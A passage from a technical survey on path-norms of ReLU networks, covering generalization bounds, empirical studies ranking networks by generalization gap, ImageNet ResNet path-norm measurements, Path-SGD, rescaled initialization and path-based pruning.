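| Barron and Klusowski | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.066 |

Barron and Klusowski also applied their result to regression. Suppose that the labels are the values of an unknown network with path-norm at most $r$, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, and that all the functions stay between $-B$ and $B$. If we fit the data by least squares within this class, the expected squared distance to the true function is at most

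$$2r\,(s+4B)\sqrt{\frac{2\,(L\ln2+\ln(2d))}{n}} .$$

We don't need to know $r$ in advance. The paper states a similar guarantee for a method that adds a multiple of the path-norm to the training error, even if the true function is not a network.

### Skip connections, pooling and several outputs

Barron and Klusowski's bound covers layered networks with one output. Gonon and colleagues extended it to general acyclic networks with biases, skip connections, pooling and any number of outputs. If inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the L1 path-norm, summed over all outputs, is at most $r$, the expected generalization gap is at most

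$$\frac{4\kappa\,r}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{L\ln\big((3+2P)K\big)+\ln\Big(\tfrac{3+2P}{1+P}\,d_{\mathrm{in}}d_{\mathrm{out}}\Big)} .$$

$\kappa$ limits how fast the error can change with the outputs. It is $\sqrt2$ for cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers. $P$ is the number of kinds of pooling (taking the largest signal and taking the second largest count as two kinds), and $K$ is the largest number of signals that any pooling unit receives. Without pooling, $P=0$ and $K=1$. Pooling units must have no biases, and biases elsewhere count as weights from one additional input.

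The proof removes units one by one because a general graph has no layers to peel. At each step it treats ReLU units, purely linear units and each kind of pooling separately, which is why $3+2P$ replaces the earlier factor of 2. Limiting the path-norm still allows single weights to be arbitrarily large, so Gonon and colleagues first rescale the network, as Barron and Klusowski did. For a residual network with 152 layers, the depth term contributes a factor of about 24, or about 13 with a sharper treatment of pooling. Depth therefore has little effect on the bound, which depends mainly on the path-norm, and the path-norm is enormous in standard image networks.

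A tiny change in the outputs can flip a prediction, so the bound does not apply directly to the share of misclassified examples. Gonon and colleagues instead use an example's margin, which is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. For any $\gamma>0$, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, plus a term like the one above with $\kappa=2/\gamma$. Doubling all the outputs doubles both the path-norm and the margins, so it does not improve the bound.

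All these results assume a limit $r$ chosen before training, but ordinary training doesn't impose one. Golowich and colleagues point out that one can apply such a bound to a series of limits, each double the last, and then use the smallest limit that the trained network satisfies. The resulting guarantee holds with slightly lower probability. It can still be computed only after training, because the theory doesn't predict what path-norm a training run will reach.

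Gonon and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness, which is that the bound does not depend on the labels. If networks with path-norm up to $r$ can fit random labels, the bound is uninformative for true labels too. They also cite experiments by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), which suggest that on some artificial datasets every bound of this worst-case type must be loose.

### Why the bounds use the L1 path-norm

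The L2 path-norm is often far smaller than the L1 path-norm, but it cannot replace it in these bounds if width is unlimited. Neyshabur and colleagues show why by copying units. Replace a hidden unit with $H$ copies that have the same incoming weights, and give each copy $1/H$ of the original outgoing weights. The function does not change. Each path of value $\phi$ through the unit becomes $H$ paths of value $\phi/H$, whose absolute values still sum to $|\phi|$. Their squares, however, sum to

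$$H\cdot\frac{\phi^2}{H^2}=\frac{\phi^2}{H}.$$

If every path passes through a copied unit, the L1 path-norm stays the same and the L2 path-norm falls by a factor of $\sqrt H$. In the eight-path network, making 100 copies each of $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves the L1 path-norm at 12 but lowers the L2 path-norm from 4.47 to 0.447.

Neyshabur and colleagues combined this with a network that memorizes the data. It has one hidden unit for each data point, active only on that point, and outgoing weights that can give each point any label with a margin of 1. Copying units in further layers then makes the L2 path-norm as small as desired, while the network still reproduces the arbitrary labels. A small L2 path-norm alone therefore does not guarantee generalization in networks with more than two layers of weights.

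They treat two-layer networks as an exception, citing a result for an infinite hidden layer that contains all possible units of norm 1, but that result assumes the hidden layer is fixed in advance. If the network may contain duplicate units and each one counts towards the norm, copying units can make the L2 path-norm arbitrarily small without changing the function, even with a single hidden layer. The norm alone then gives no bound. If the width is fixed at $H$, there is a bound, but it has an extra factor of $\sqrt H$ for each hidden layer. For two hidden layers of 100 units, these factors multiply to 100.

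Networks need a larger L1 path-norm to memorize more points. If a class of networks can fit every labelling of $n$ points with a margin of 1, it can match any random signs, so its Rademacher complexity is at least 1. Barron and Klusowski's bound must therefore also be at least 1. For 60,000 MNIST digits and three layers of weights, at least one labelling then requires an L1 path-norm of 56 or more, however wide the network is.

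### No credit for reusing a unit

Duplicating a shared unit, with one copy for each unit it feeds, leaves every path value unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues repeat this step from the output backwards until the hidden units and the output form a tree. If the original network had the smallest possible path-norm for its function, so does the tree, which proves their result that reaching a function's smallest path-norm never requires reusing hidden units.

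The tree can be far larger than the original network. For example, a fully connected network with one output and five hidden layers of ten units each has 50 hidden units. Unfolding it gives ten units in the last hidden layer, 100 in the one before, and so on up to 100,000 in the first, for a total of 111,110. The tree has the same path-norm as the original, and hence the same bound if the other terms are equal.

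Such copies do increase the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalizes. Unfolding the eight-path network duplicates $u_1$ and $u_2$, which raises this sum from 16 to 23 while the path-norm remains 12. If deep networks generalize well partly because they reuse features, bounds based only on the path-norm cannot explain how that reuse helps.

With unlimited width, the functions with L1 path-norm at most $r$ form a convex set, because two networks can be placed side by side and their weighted average is another network within the limit. Despite this convexity, Neyshabur and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions, even with one hidden layer, if $r$ is allowed to grow somewhat faster than the number of inputs.

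### An equality for the squared error

Kawaguchi and colleagues took a different approach in 2017. Instead of bounding the gap for a whole class of functions, they wrote the gap of one trained network as an equality. A network's output is the inner product of the path features $\psi(x)$, which combine gates and input coordinates, and the path vector $\Phi$. For one output, the squared error is therefore

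$$(\psi(x)\cdot\Phi-y)^2=\Phi^\top\psi(x)\psi(x)^\top\Phi-2y\,\psi(x)\cdot\Phi+y^2 .$$

Subtracting the average over the training data from the expected value on new data gives their Theorem 7:

$$\text{gap}=\Phi^\top G\,\Phi+2\,v\cdot\Phi+c\ \le\ \lambda_{\max}(G)\,\|\Phi\|_2^2+2\,\|v\|_2\,\|\Phi\|_2+c .$$

The matrix $G$ is the expected value of $\psi\psi^\top$ minus its training average, and $\lambda_{\max}(G)$ is its largest eigenvalue. The vector $v$ is the training average of $y\psi$ minus its expected value, and $c$ is the corresponding difference for $y^2$. The theorem holds for any dataset, however it was generated, and its bound has no factor that grows exponentially with depth.

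Kawaguchi and colleagues interpret the formula as explaining how a network with a large path-norm can still generalize. The gap is small if the path features have similar averages on the training data and on new data, or if the path vector points in directions where the averages differ little. The formula contains the L2 path-norm, but copying units does not lower its value. If every path splits into $H$ equal parts, $\|\Phi\|_2^2$ falls by a factor of $H$, but the path features repeat $H$ times, so $\lambda_{\max}(G)$, if positive, rises by the same factor.

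In an appendix, Gonon and colleagues object that this derivation replaces one unknown quantity with two of the same kind. Both $G$ and $v$ compare expected values with training averages, and their path features depend on gates that training has adapted to the same data. Bounding $G$ and $v$ is therefore as hard as bounding the gap, and would require Rademacher complexity, PAC-Bayes or some new idea.

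If the memorizing network returns the correct label on every training point and zero almost everywhere else, the equality correctly gives a gap equal to the expected value of $y^2$. But evaluating $G$ and $v$ requires already knowing that the network's units are off on new data. Kawaguchi and colleagues concede that an equality is always available, since the gap equals itself, but argue that theirs is useful because it shows the role of the path-norm.

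They did prove a probabilistic bound for their two-phase training with frozen gates. Path features are independent across the examples not used to set the gates, so their averages are predictable. However, Gonon and colleagues point out that this result applies to models with separate weights for the gates and the path values. An ordinary network uses the same weights for both.

### Removing rescaling from PAC-Bayes bounds

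PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the worst case over a class by considering a random network. Let $P$ be the distribution over the weights chosen before training, and $Q$ the one chosen afterwards, typically the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. The bound for networks drawn from $Q$ is their average training error plus a term that, at its best, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)}{2n}},$$

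where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. With 55,000 training images, this term exceeds 1 once the divergence passes 110,000.

Rouchouse and colleagues made this term independent of rescaling by proving that one can instead measure the divergence between the distributions of the path vectors together with the signs of the weights. The signs are needed because the path vector alone does not determine the function; for instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both have a single path of value 1. This version of the bound is never worse than the original, because treating equivalent weights as one cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

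Unfortunately, nobody knows how to compute it for realistic networks. Even if all the weights are independent Gaussian variables, their products are not Gaussian, and paths that share an edge have dependent values. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore ordered four divergences from smallest to largest:

1. the divergence between the distributions of path vectors and signs;
2. the smallest divergence that random rescaling can achieve, where the factors may depend on the weights;
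3. the smallest divergence that fixed rescaling can achieve, with one factor per hidden unit;
4. the divergence between the original distributions of weights.

Any of the four gives a valid bound, and the version with fixed factors can be computed. If $P$ is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the problem of choosing the factors is strictly convex in their logarithms, so it has a single best solution. The algorithm adjusts one unit at a time with an explicit formula and converges to that solution from any starting point. For a unit with as many incoming as outgoing weights, the best factor makes the expected sum of squares of the incoming weights equal to that of the outgoing weights.

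The tested networks had 25,000 to 1.5 million weights for MNIST and about 5.2 million for CIFAR-10. The bounds typically halved, as expected from the square root when the divergence falls to a quarter. This made only some of them informative, because a bound must start below 2 for halving to bring it below 1. Even a bound just under 1 is far above the actual error rates, which were between 2% and 4% on MNIST and 14% on CIFAR-10.

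The improvement also depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. Switching to path values can increase the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far one must move one distribution to turn it into the other. Rouchouse and colleagues give the example of a network with one hidden unit, whose two weights are both 3 in one setting and both 0 in another. The distance between the weights is 6, but the distance between the path values and signs is 11. The Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot increase in this way, but it is not known how much the path-vector version would improve on the best fixed rescaling.

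## How path-norms behave in trained networks

The path-norm could help explain generalization even if the bounds based on it are far too large to be informative, because it could still rank networks by their generalization gap. Multiplying every network's path-norm by a million would make the bounds useless without changing the ranking.

### Ranking networks by generalization gap

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main experiment trained $3^7=2{,}187$ networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three settings for seven hyperparameters: depth, width, learning rate, batch size, optimizer, weight decay and dropout.

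Training stopped at the same training loss for every network, because differences in that loss would otherwise have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy. Almost all the networks then classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so differences in the gap came almost entirely from errors on new images.

To score a measure, they took every pair of networks and checked whether the one with the larger value also had the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation summarizes the result:

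$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. The L2 path-norm scored 0.373, which means it put about 69% of pairs in the right order. The table compares it with some of the other measures. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

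| Measure | All pairs | Pairs differing only in depth | Average over the seven hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 path-norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.311 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.073 | 0.330 | 0.052 |
| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.341 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | −0.297 | −0.909 | 0.117 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.434 |
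| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.516 |

A negative score means that networks with larger values tended to generalize better, the opposite of what a complexity measure should show. The path-norm did much better than the other norms, but a sharpness measure did better still. The sharpness measure is based on how much the weights can change, relative to their size, before the training error reaches 10%.

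Much of the path-norm's success came from depth. Deeper networks generalized better in this experiment, and Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure which captured depth perfectly and otherwise guessed at random would score 0.362, almost as much as the path-norm. They therefore also computed the last column, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and weights each hyperparameter equally. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 there. The path-norm has a positive score for every hyperparameter, but its average score over the hyperparameters other than depth is only 0.21, and its score for learning rate is 0.05.

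The same pattern appeared on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The path-norm's correlation over all pairs rose to 0.563, but ranking the networks by depth alone would have given 0.624. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information the path-norm gives about which of two networks has the larger gap. The result was 0.103, but only 0.032 once the depths of both networks were known.

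### The worst case and the disagreement about depth

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages hide failures, so a theory of generalization should be judged by its worst prediction within the range of cases it should cover. They trained convolutional networks with 1,000 combinations of depth, width, learning rate, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), using ten random seeds for each.

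They then compared two combinations that differed in one respect, such as three blocks of layers instead of four. Pairing each of the ten networks from one combination with each of the ten from the other gives 100 pairs, and the sign-error is the share of these that a measure puts in the wrong order. They discarded pairs whose gaps were too similar to tell apart with a test set of 10,000 images, and gave more weight to pairs with clearer differences. A measure's final score was its largest sign-error across all such pairs of combinations.

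All 24 measures tested, including the path-norm, had a largest sign-error of 1, meaning that for each measure there was at least one change of setting after which it ranked every pair wrongly. This is a severe test, since one bad comparison among thousands is enough to fail it. The path-norm still did well on average. It was also among the best measures in a separate test of how well a linear function of each measure could predict the size of the gap in the worst case.

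The two studies disagree most clearly about depth. For depth on CIFAR-10, the path-norm was nearly perfect in the first study, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure did much better than chance on average. Their path-norm results on SVHN contained no depth errors, so the depth errors all came from CIFAR-10.

They attribute such differences mainly to the networks. Most networks in the earlier study used dropout, but none of theirs did. The earlier study also varied weight decay, which they did not use. Its networks had two, four or eight blocks, while theirs had between two and six. Their smaller networks overfitted CIFAR-10 badly.

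Filtering out noise also changes the results. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 had differences in the gap large enough to count. Dziugaite and colleagues pooled the two datasets in their main analysis, which makes the overall scores hard to compare. But the disagreement remains on CIFAR-10 alone, so pooling cannot explain it. They did not vary the other differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

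A norm can also predict the gap without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a linear classifier's error does not depend on the size of its weight vector, because doubling the vector leaves every predicted class unchanged. Doubling the weights and biases of a network's output layer likewise doubles its path-norm without changing its predicted classes. Any correlation between path-norm and error must therefore depend partly on how training sets the scale of the weights.

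### Other quantities called path-norms

Both studies measured the L2 path-norm, but the bounds in the previous section use the L1 path-norm. The two norms can rank networks differently, so the correlations above are not direct evidence about the L1 path-norm.

A more recent benchmark uses the name for something else. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both clean images and images with added corruptions or perturbations. Sharpness measures were fairly reliable in both cases, while the results for norms were mixed. For the path-norm, they used

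$$\sum_\ell \ln\|W_\ell\|_F ,$$

where $\|W_\ell\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm of layer $\ell$. They gave as their reason that exact path-norms are intractable at scale. But one forward pass computes the exact value, and Jiang and colleagues had already computed it for thousands of networks.

The substitution matters because this sum is the logarithm of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, so it ranks networks in the same order as that product. In the table above, the product and the path-norm have correlations of −0.297 and 0.373, and their results for depth are almost opposite. The benchmark's results under this name are therefore weak evidence about the path-norm.

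Rescaling a single unit also changes the sum. In the eight-path network, the product of the Frobenius norms is $\sqrt7\cdot\sqrt7\cdot\sqrt2\approx9.9$. Rescaling $u_2$ by a factor of 10, as before, raises the product to about 71, while the L2 path-norm remains 4.47. The product is unchanged only under more limited rescalings, such as multiplying one whole layer by a number and dividing the next by it.

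Gonon and colleagues also mention a 2022 bound by E and colleagues for functions related to infinitely deep residual networks. The bound uses an analogue of the path-norm, but it is unclear what the result implies for the path-norm of a real network.

### The bound for ImageNet networks

To find out whether the L1 bound is informative in practice, Gonon and colleagues computed it for ResNets, a family of image classifiers with skip connections. The networks were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For ResNet18 and the cross-entropy loss, the bound on the generalization gap is

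$$\sqrt2\cdot 0.088\cdot\|\Phi\|_1 .$$

The factor 0.088 is computed from the number of training images, the network's depth, the numbers of inputs and outputs, and the largest input value. A sharper treatment of max-pooling lowers it to 0.060. For ResNet152, the factor is still only 0.23.

The training loss of these networks is typically between 1 and 2, and the generalization gap is similar. An informative bound should therefore be around 1, which requires an L1 path-norm of about 10 or less, but the pretrained ResNet18 has an L1 path-norm of $1.3\times10^{30}$.

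| Network | L1 path-norm | L2 path-norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | $1.3\times10^{30}$ | $2.5\times10^{2}$ |
| ResNet34 | overflow | $1.1\times10^{2}$ |
| ResNet50 | overflow | $2.0\times10^{8}$ |
| ResNet101 | overflow | $2.9\times10^{9}$ |
| ResNet152 | overflow | $8.9\times10^{10}$ |

"Overflow" means the computation exceeded the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about $3.4\times10^{38}$. The L2 values are far smaller, but this does not make the bound useful, because copying units can make the L2 path-norm arbitrarily small without changing the function.

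The version of the bound for misclassified images is no more informative. Raising the margin $\gamma$ shrinks its path-norm term, but that term is still about $10^{28}$ at $\gamma=30$, roughly the largest margin on any training image. For larger $\gamma$, every training image counts as an error, so the bound exceeds 1 regardless of the path-norm.

The L2 path-norm also grows sharply between ResNet34 and ResNet50, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiment it usually fell with depth. The ResNets don't isolate the effect of depth, however, because the three deepest also have a different type of block and come from a different release of pretrained weights than the other two. The amount of training data had no clear effect on the L1 path-norm when Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet18 on between half and one thirty-second of the images.

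A network can be accurate with a path-norm far below $10^{30}$. Gonon and colleagues trained their own ResNet18 and then removed its smallest weights over 19 rounds. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights in every convolutional layer and 10% in the final layer, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. The L1 path-norm fell from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{17}$, shrinking by a factor of roughly three to ten per round.

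For the first eleven rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the original. After all 19 rounds, when each convolutional layer had about 1.4% of its weights left, it was far more accurate than guessing. These results come from a single training run. The value $10^{17}$ is still about 16 orders of magnitude too large.

Pruning is effective at reducing the path-norm because a path disappears as soon as it loses one weight. If weights were removed at random, only about 2% of the paths through all 18 layers would survive each round. The path-norm falls more slowly than this, partly because pruning removes the smallest weights first.

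### Why the path-norm is so large

ResNet18's L1 path-norm is so large mainly because the network has so many paths. For a list of $P$ numbers, the L1 norm is at most $\sqrt P$ times the L2 norm. The ratio of ResNet18's L1 path-norm to its L2 path-norm is about $5\times10^{27}$, so the network must have more than $10^{55}$ paths. Their average absolute value is at most $5\times10^{-26}$, but the L1 path-norm adds them all up as if they were all active and all pushed the output in the same direction.

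If every unit is on for half of all inputs, independently of the others, a path through the 17 ReLU layers of ResNet18 is active for one input in 131,072. The max-pooling layer passes on only one of nine signals, which reduces this to about one in a million. By this rough estimate, counting only active paths would remove about six of the roughly 29 excess orders of magnitude.

The signs of the weights probably matter much more. If each sign were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the values of any group of paths would typically sum to no more than the group's L2 norm in absolute value. ResNet18 has about 150 million pairs of an input coordinate and an output. Even with every path active, the expected sum of the absolute slopes over all these pairs would then be at most about three million, compared with an L1 path-norm of $10^{30}$. Trained weights are not random,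 and convolutional layers reuse the same weights many times, so the true figure could be quite different. But the gap is so large that cancellation between paths is likely to explain most of the excess.

Weight sharing in convolutional layers also makes the bound loose. The bound treats each use of a shared weight as a separate weight that could take any value, so it has to cover a far larger class of functions than the network can compute. Gonon and colleagues suggest that an analysis that accounts for the sharing could give a tighter bound.

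Besides the average slope, they propose weighting each path by how often it is active. Both averages can be much smaller than the path-norm, which is 12 in the eight-path network. If the five inputs used earlier to illustrate that network's linear regions are equally likely, the absolute values of the active paths sum to 5.2 on average, and the absolute slope averages 2.8. The existing proof does not cover such averages.

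Experiments on ranking give this idea some indirect support. In the CIFAR-10 study, the size of the gradient with respect to the input, which reflects slopes at real images, ranked networks slightly better than the path-norm did. Averaged over five repetitions, its correlation over all pairs was 0.384, compared with 0.372 for the path-norm. When each hyperparameter had equal weight, the correlations were 0.337 for the gradient and 0.298 for the path-norm.

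In the benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, a similar measure was among the best for choosing a network with a small gap on corrupted or perturbed images. On a scale where 0 is the best available network and 1 the worst, networks chosen with it averaged 0.135, compared with 0.394 for networks chosen at random. However, a measure can rank networks well without providing a bound.

The remaining option is to train the networks differently instead of changing the bound. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether this, perhaps by penalizing the path-norm, could produce accurate networks with an informative bound.

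## Uses of the path vector in training, pruning and identifiability

Path-norms are too large to give useful guarantees for large image networks, but the path vector has other uses. The 2026 perspective paper *What Survives of Path Norms?* therefore argues that the vector is more valuable than the path-norm, the single number computed from it. The paper's examples include training methods, pruning, identifiability (whether one can recover the weights from the function) and the quantities that training conserves. If this view is right, the path vector should do something in each case that neither the raw weights nor the path-norm can.

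### Path-SGD

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the error fastest for a given change in the weights, measured by Euclidean distance. Rescaling changes this distance. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur and colleagues measured the change in the path vector instead. Let $g_e$ be the derivative of the error with respect to the weight $w_e$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. The ideal step $\Delta$ then minimizes

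$$\eta\sum_e g_e\Delta_e+\tfrac12\,\|\Phi(w+\Delta)-\Phi(w)\|_2^2 .$$

This is hard to solve exactly because each path value depends on several weights, so they solved it for each weight separately, with the others fixed. Changing $w_e$ by $\Delta_e$ changes the value of each path through $e$ by $\Delta_e$ times the product of the path's other weights. The squared distance is therefore $\gamma_e\Delta_e^2$, where

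$$\gamma_e=\sum_{p\,\ni\, e}\ \prod_{e'\in p,\ e'\ne e}w_{e'}^2 ,$$

and the best step is

$$\Delta_e=-\frac{\eta\,g_e}{\gamma_e}.$$

This is the ordinary gradient step divided by $\gamma_e$, which measures the strength of the paths through the weight.

The division makes the method invariant to rescaling. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, the gradient for each incoming weight is divided by $c$. Its divisor is divided by $c^2$, because every path through that weight also contains one of the unit's outgoing weights. The step is therefore multiplied by $c$, as the weight was. The same argument with $1/c$ covers the outgoing weights, so the original and rescaled networks still compute the same function after each step.

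The two one-unit networks from earlier, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ and $0.003\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2000x-2000)$, both output 6 at $x=2$. The table shows their outputs after one step with $\eta=0.1$, if the derivative of the error with respect to the output is 1.

| Network | After a gradient step | After a Path-SGD step |
|---|---|---|
| $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ | 1.4 | 5.45 |
| $0.003\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2000x-2000)$ | about −400,000 | 5.45 |

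Each divisor is the product of a sum over routes into the weight's edge and a sum over routes out of it, so one forward and one backward pass with squared weights give all the divisors. This takes about as much compute as adding one training example to each batch, or 1% more for batches of 100.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdaGrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SGD and AdaGrad performed much worse from the unbalanced starts described earlier, while Path-SGD produced identical curves from balanced and unbalanced starts. From balanced starts, Path-SGD often reached a given error sooner, and its final test error was sometimes considerably lower, but SGD generalized slightly better on CIFAR-100. All the networks had two hidden layers, so the experiments provide little evidence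 about deep ones.

The divisors also ignore the data, since they count every path as if it were always active. A follow-up paper, *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015), assigns each unit the measure $\sqrt{w^\top R\,w}$, where $w$ holds the unit's incoming weights and the matrix $R$ can be chosen. If $R$ is diagonal and holds the squared measures of the earlier units, the result is the L2 path-norm, and steepest descent gives Path-SGD. If $R$ holds the average products of the incoming signals, steepest descent gives a simplified form of the natural gradient, which measures a step by its effect on the network's predictions. Batch normalization fits the same framework, with the covariance of the signals as $R$, but it works by reparametrizing the weights and is not invariant to rescaling.

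### Choosing the starting weights

Lebeurrier and colleagues' method, path-conditioned training, changes only the starting point of ordinary gradient training. It starts from a chosen rescaling of the random initial weights, one of many that leave the network's function unchanged.

To see why the choice matters, let $J$ be the Jacobian of the path vector, the matrix of derivatives of the path values with respect to the weights. Near the current weights, the training error $L$ depends on the weights only through the path vector. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, the path vector therefore changes as

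$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-JJ^\top\,\nabla_\Phi L .$$

Lebeurrier and colleagues call $JJ^\top$ the path kernel. It has a row and a column for each path, whereas the path kernel of Lakshminarayanan and Singh compares inputs. If $JJ^\top$ were the identity matrix, training would move the path values $\Phi$ in the direction $-\nabla_\Phi L$. Rescaling changes $JJ^\top$ but not $\Phi$ or $\nabla_\Phi L$.

For the one-unit network with path values $uv$ and $uw$,

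$$JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}u^2+v^2&vw\\vw&u^2+w^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $u=3$, $v=2$ and $w=-2$, its eigenvalues are 17 and 9, so training can change the path values at similar speeds in every direction. In the version rescaled by 1,000, the eigenvalues are about 8 million and 0.000009, so training can change the path values at a useful speed in only one direction.

For a large network, $JJ^\top$ is far too big to compute. Lebeurrier and colleagues therefore measure its distance from a multiple of the identity with a log-determinant formula that needs only one number per weight, the diagonal of $J^\top J$. These numbers are the divisors $\gamma_e$ of Path-SGD. For a network with $n$ weights and biases, the method looks for the rescaling that minimizes

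$$n\ln\Big(\sum_e\gamma_e\Big)-\sum_e\ln\gamma_e ,$$

which is smallest when all the divisors are equal. Gradient descent and Path-SGD would then take the same first step, apart from the overall step size. In the one-unit example, multiplying the original incoming weight and bias by 1.03 makes all three divisors 8.49, and the method finds these same weights from either version of the network.

The minimization is convex, with an explicit formula for adjusting one unit at a time, and about ten passes over the units are enough. It is done only once, and Lebeurrier and colleagues measured its overhead at between 22% and 103% of one training epoch.

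On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. A convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy, compared with 77% for both standard initialization and a method that rescales after every step to keep the weights small. These gains were largest at small learning rates and faded as the learning rate rose, so they may matter less once the learning rate has been tuned.

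The method corrects little when all layers have the same width and standard random weights, because the divisors are then almost equal. It helps more when widths vary. In MNIST autoencoders, the benefit grew with stronger compression, which makes the widths more uneven.

### Comparing two networks

The L1 path-norm limits how much a network's output changes when its input changes. In their 2024 paper on path-metrics, published at the ICML conference in 2025, Gonon and colleagues bounded the effect of changing the weights. For two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the weights and biases of one architecture, and any input $x$,

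$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1\le\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\;\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1 .$$

The two networks can have different gates, but no weight or bias may be positive in one network and negative in the other, though it may be zero in either. This condition is needed because the networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ have the same path vector, so the right-hand side would be zero even though their outputs differ.

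The proof changes $\theta$ gradually into $\theta'$, keeping the sign of every weight and changing the logarithm of its absolute value at a constant speed. The logarithm of each absolute path value then also changes at a constant speed, so the path value itself is monotonic. The gates for the input $x$ flip only finitely many times. Between flips, the sum over paths limits the change in the output to the change in the path vector times $\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)$. The output is continuous, so it does not jump at a flip. Because the path values are monotonic, the changes in the path vector between flips add up to the distance between its initial and final values, which gives the bound. If a weight changed sign, it would have to pass through zero, and its path values could shrink to zero and return without adding to the final distance.

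Many practical changes satisfy the sign condition, including pruning, rounding weights to fewer digits and small enough gradient steps. The distance is also easy to compute for pruning, because removing weights sets some path values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It equals the difference between the L1 path-norms of the original and pruned networks. For arbitrary pairs of networks, this difference is only a lower bound on the distance.

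In the eight-path network, removing the weight from $u_2$ to $v_1$ deletes two paths, with values −2 and 1. The path-norm falls from 12 to 9, so the distance is 3. At the input $(2,1)$, the bound on the change in output is $2\cdot3=6$, and the actual change is 3, from −3 to 0.

### Pruning by path strength

One way to use the bound for pruning is to remove the weights whose removal changes the path vector least. Gonon and colleagues score each weight by the sum of the absolute values of the paths through it. Removing several weights changes the output on an input $x$ by at most the sum of their scores times $\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)$. Each score equals the weight times the derivative of the L1 path-norm with respect to it, so all the scores can be computed with one forward and one backward pass, which took 32 milliseconds for ResNet18.

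The usual alternative, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. In the eight-path network, eight of the ten weights have absolute value 1, so magnitude cannot rank them. Their path scores range from 2 to 7, and the weight from $v_1$ to the output has the highest score and accounts for more than half of the path-norm. If we multiply the incoming weights of $u_2$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, magnitude pruning removes those outgoing weights first, even though their path scores are still 3, above the lowest score in the network.

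SynFlow, a 2020 method by Tanaka and colleagues, already used the same score for layered networks. It prunes a network before training, without data, and recomputes the scores over many rounds. The newer work adds the guarantee on the outputs and covers skip connections and pooling. Lebeurrier and colleagues also mention a related 2021 method by Patil and Dovrolis, which selects weights that maximize the trace of $JJ^\top$.

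Gonon and colleagues tested their score on a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They pruned the network once, reset the remaining weights to the values they had after five epochs, and retrained for 85 epochs. In a second version, they first rescaled each channel between pairs of convolutional layers by a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random. The table gives test accuracy in percent; the unpruned network reached 67.7%.

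| Share of weights removed | Path score | Magnitude | Magnitude after random rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.8 |
| 20% | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| 60% | 67.9 | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| 80% | 66.0 | 66.5 | 15.8 |

The path score gives the same results with and without the rescaling, which was deliberately extreme. On the network as trained, magnitude pruning was slightly more accurate at every level, by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

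The guarantee is also of little use at this scale. When magnitude pruning reduces a path-norm of about $10^{30}$ to a third of its value, the bound still allows the outputs to change by more than $10^{29}$. Pruning by path score uses only the ranking of the weights, and that ranking can be useful even if the bound is far too large.

### Recovering the weights

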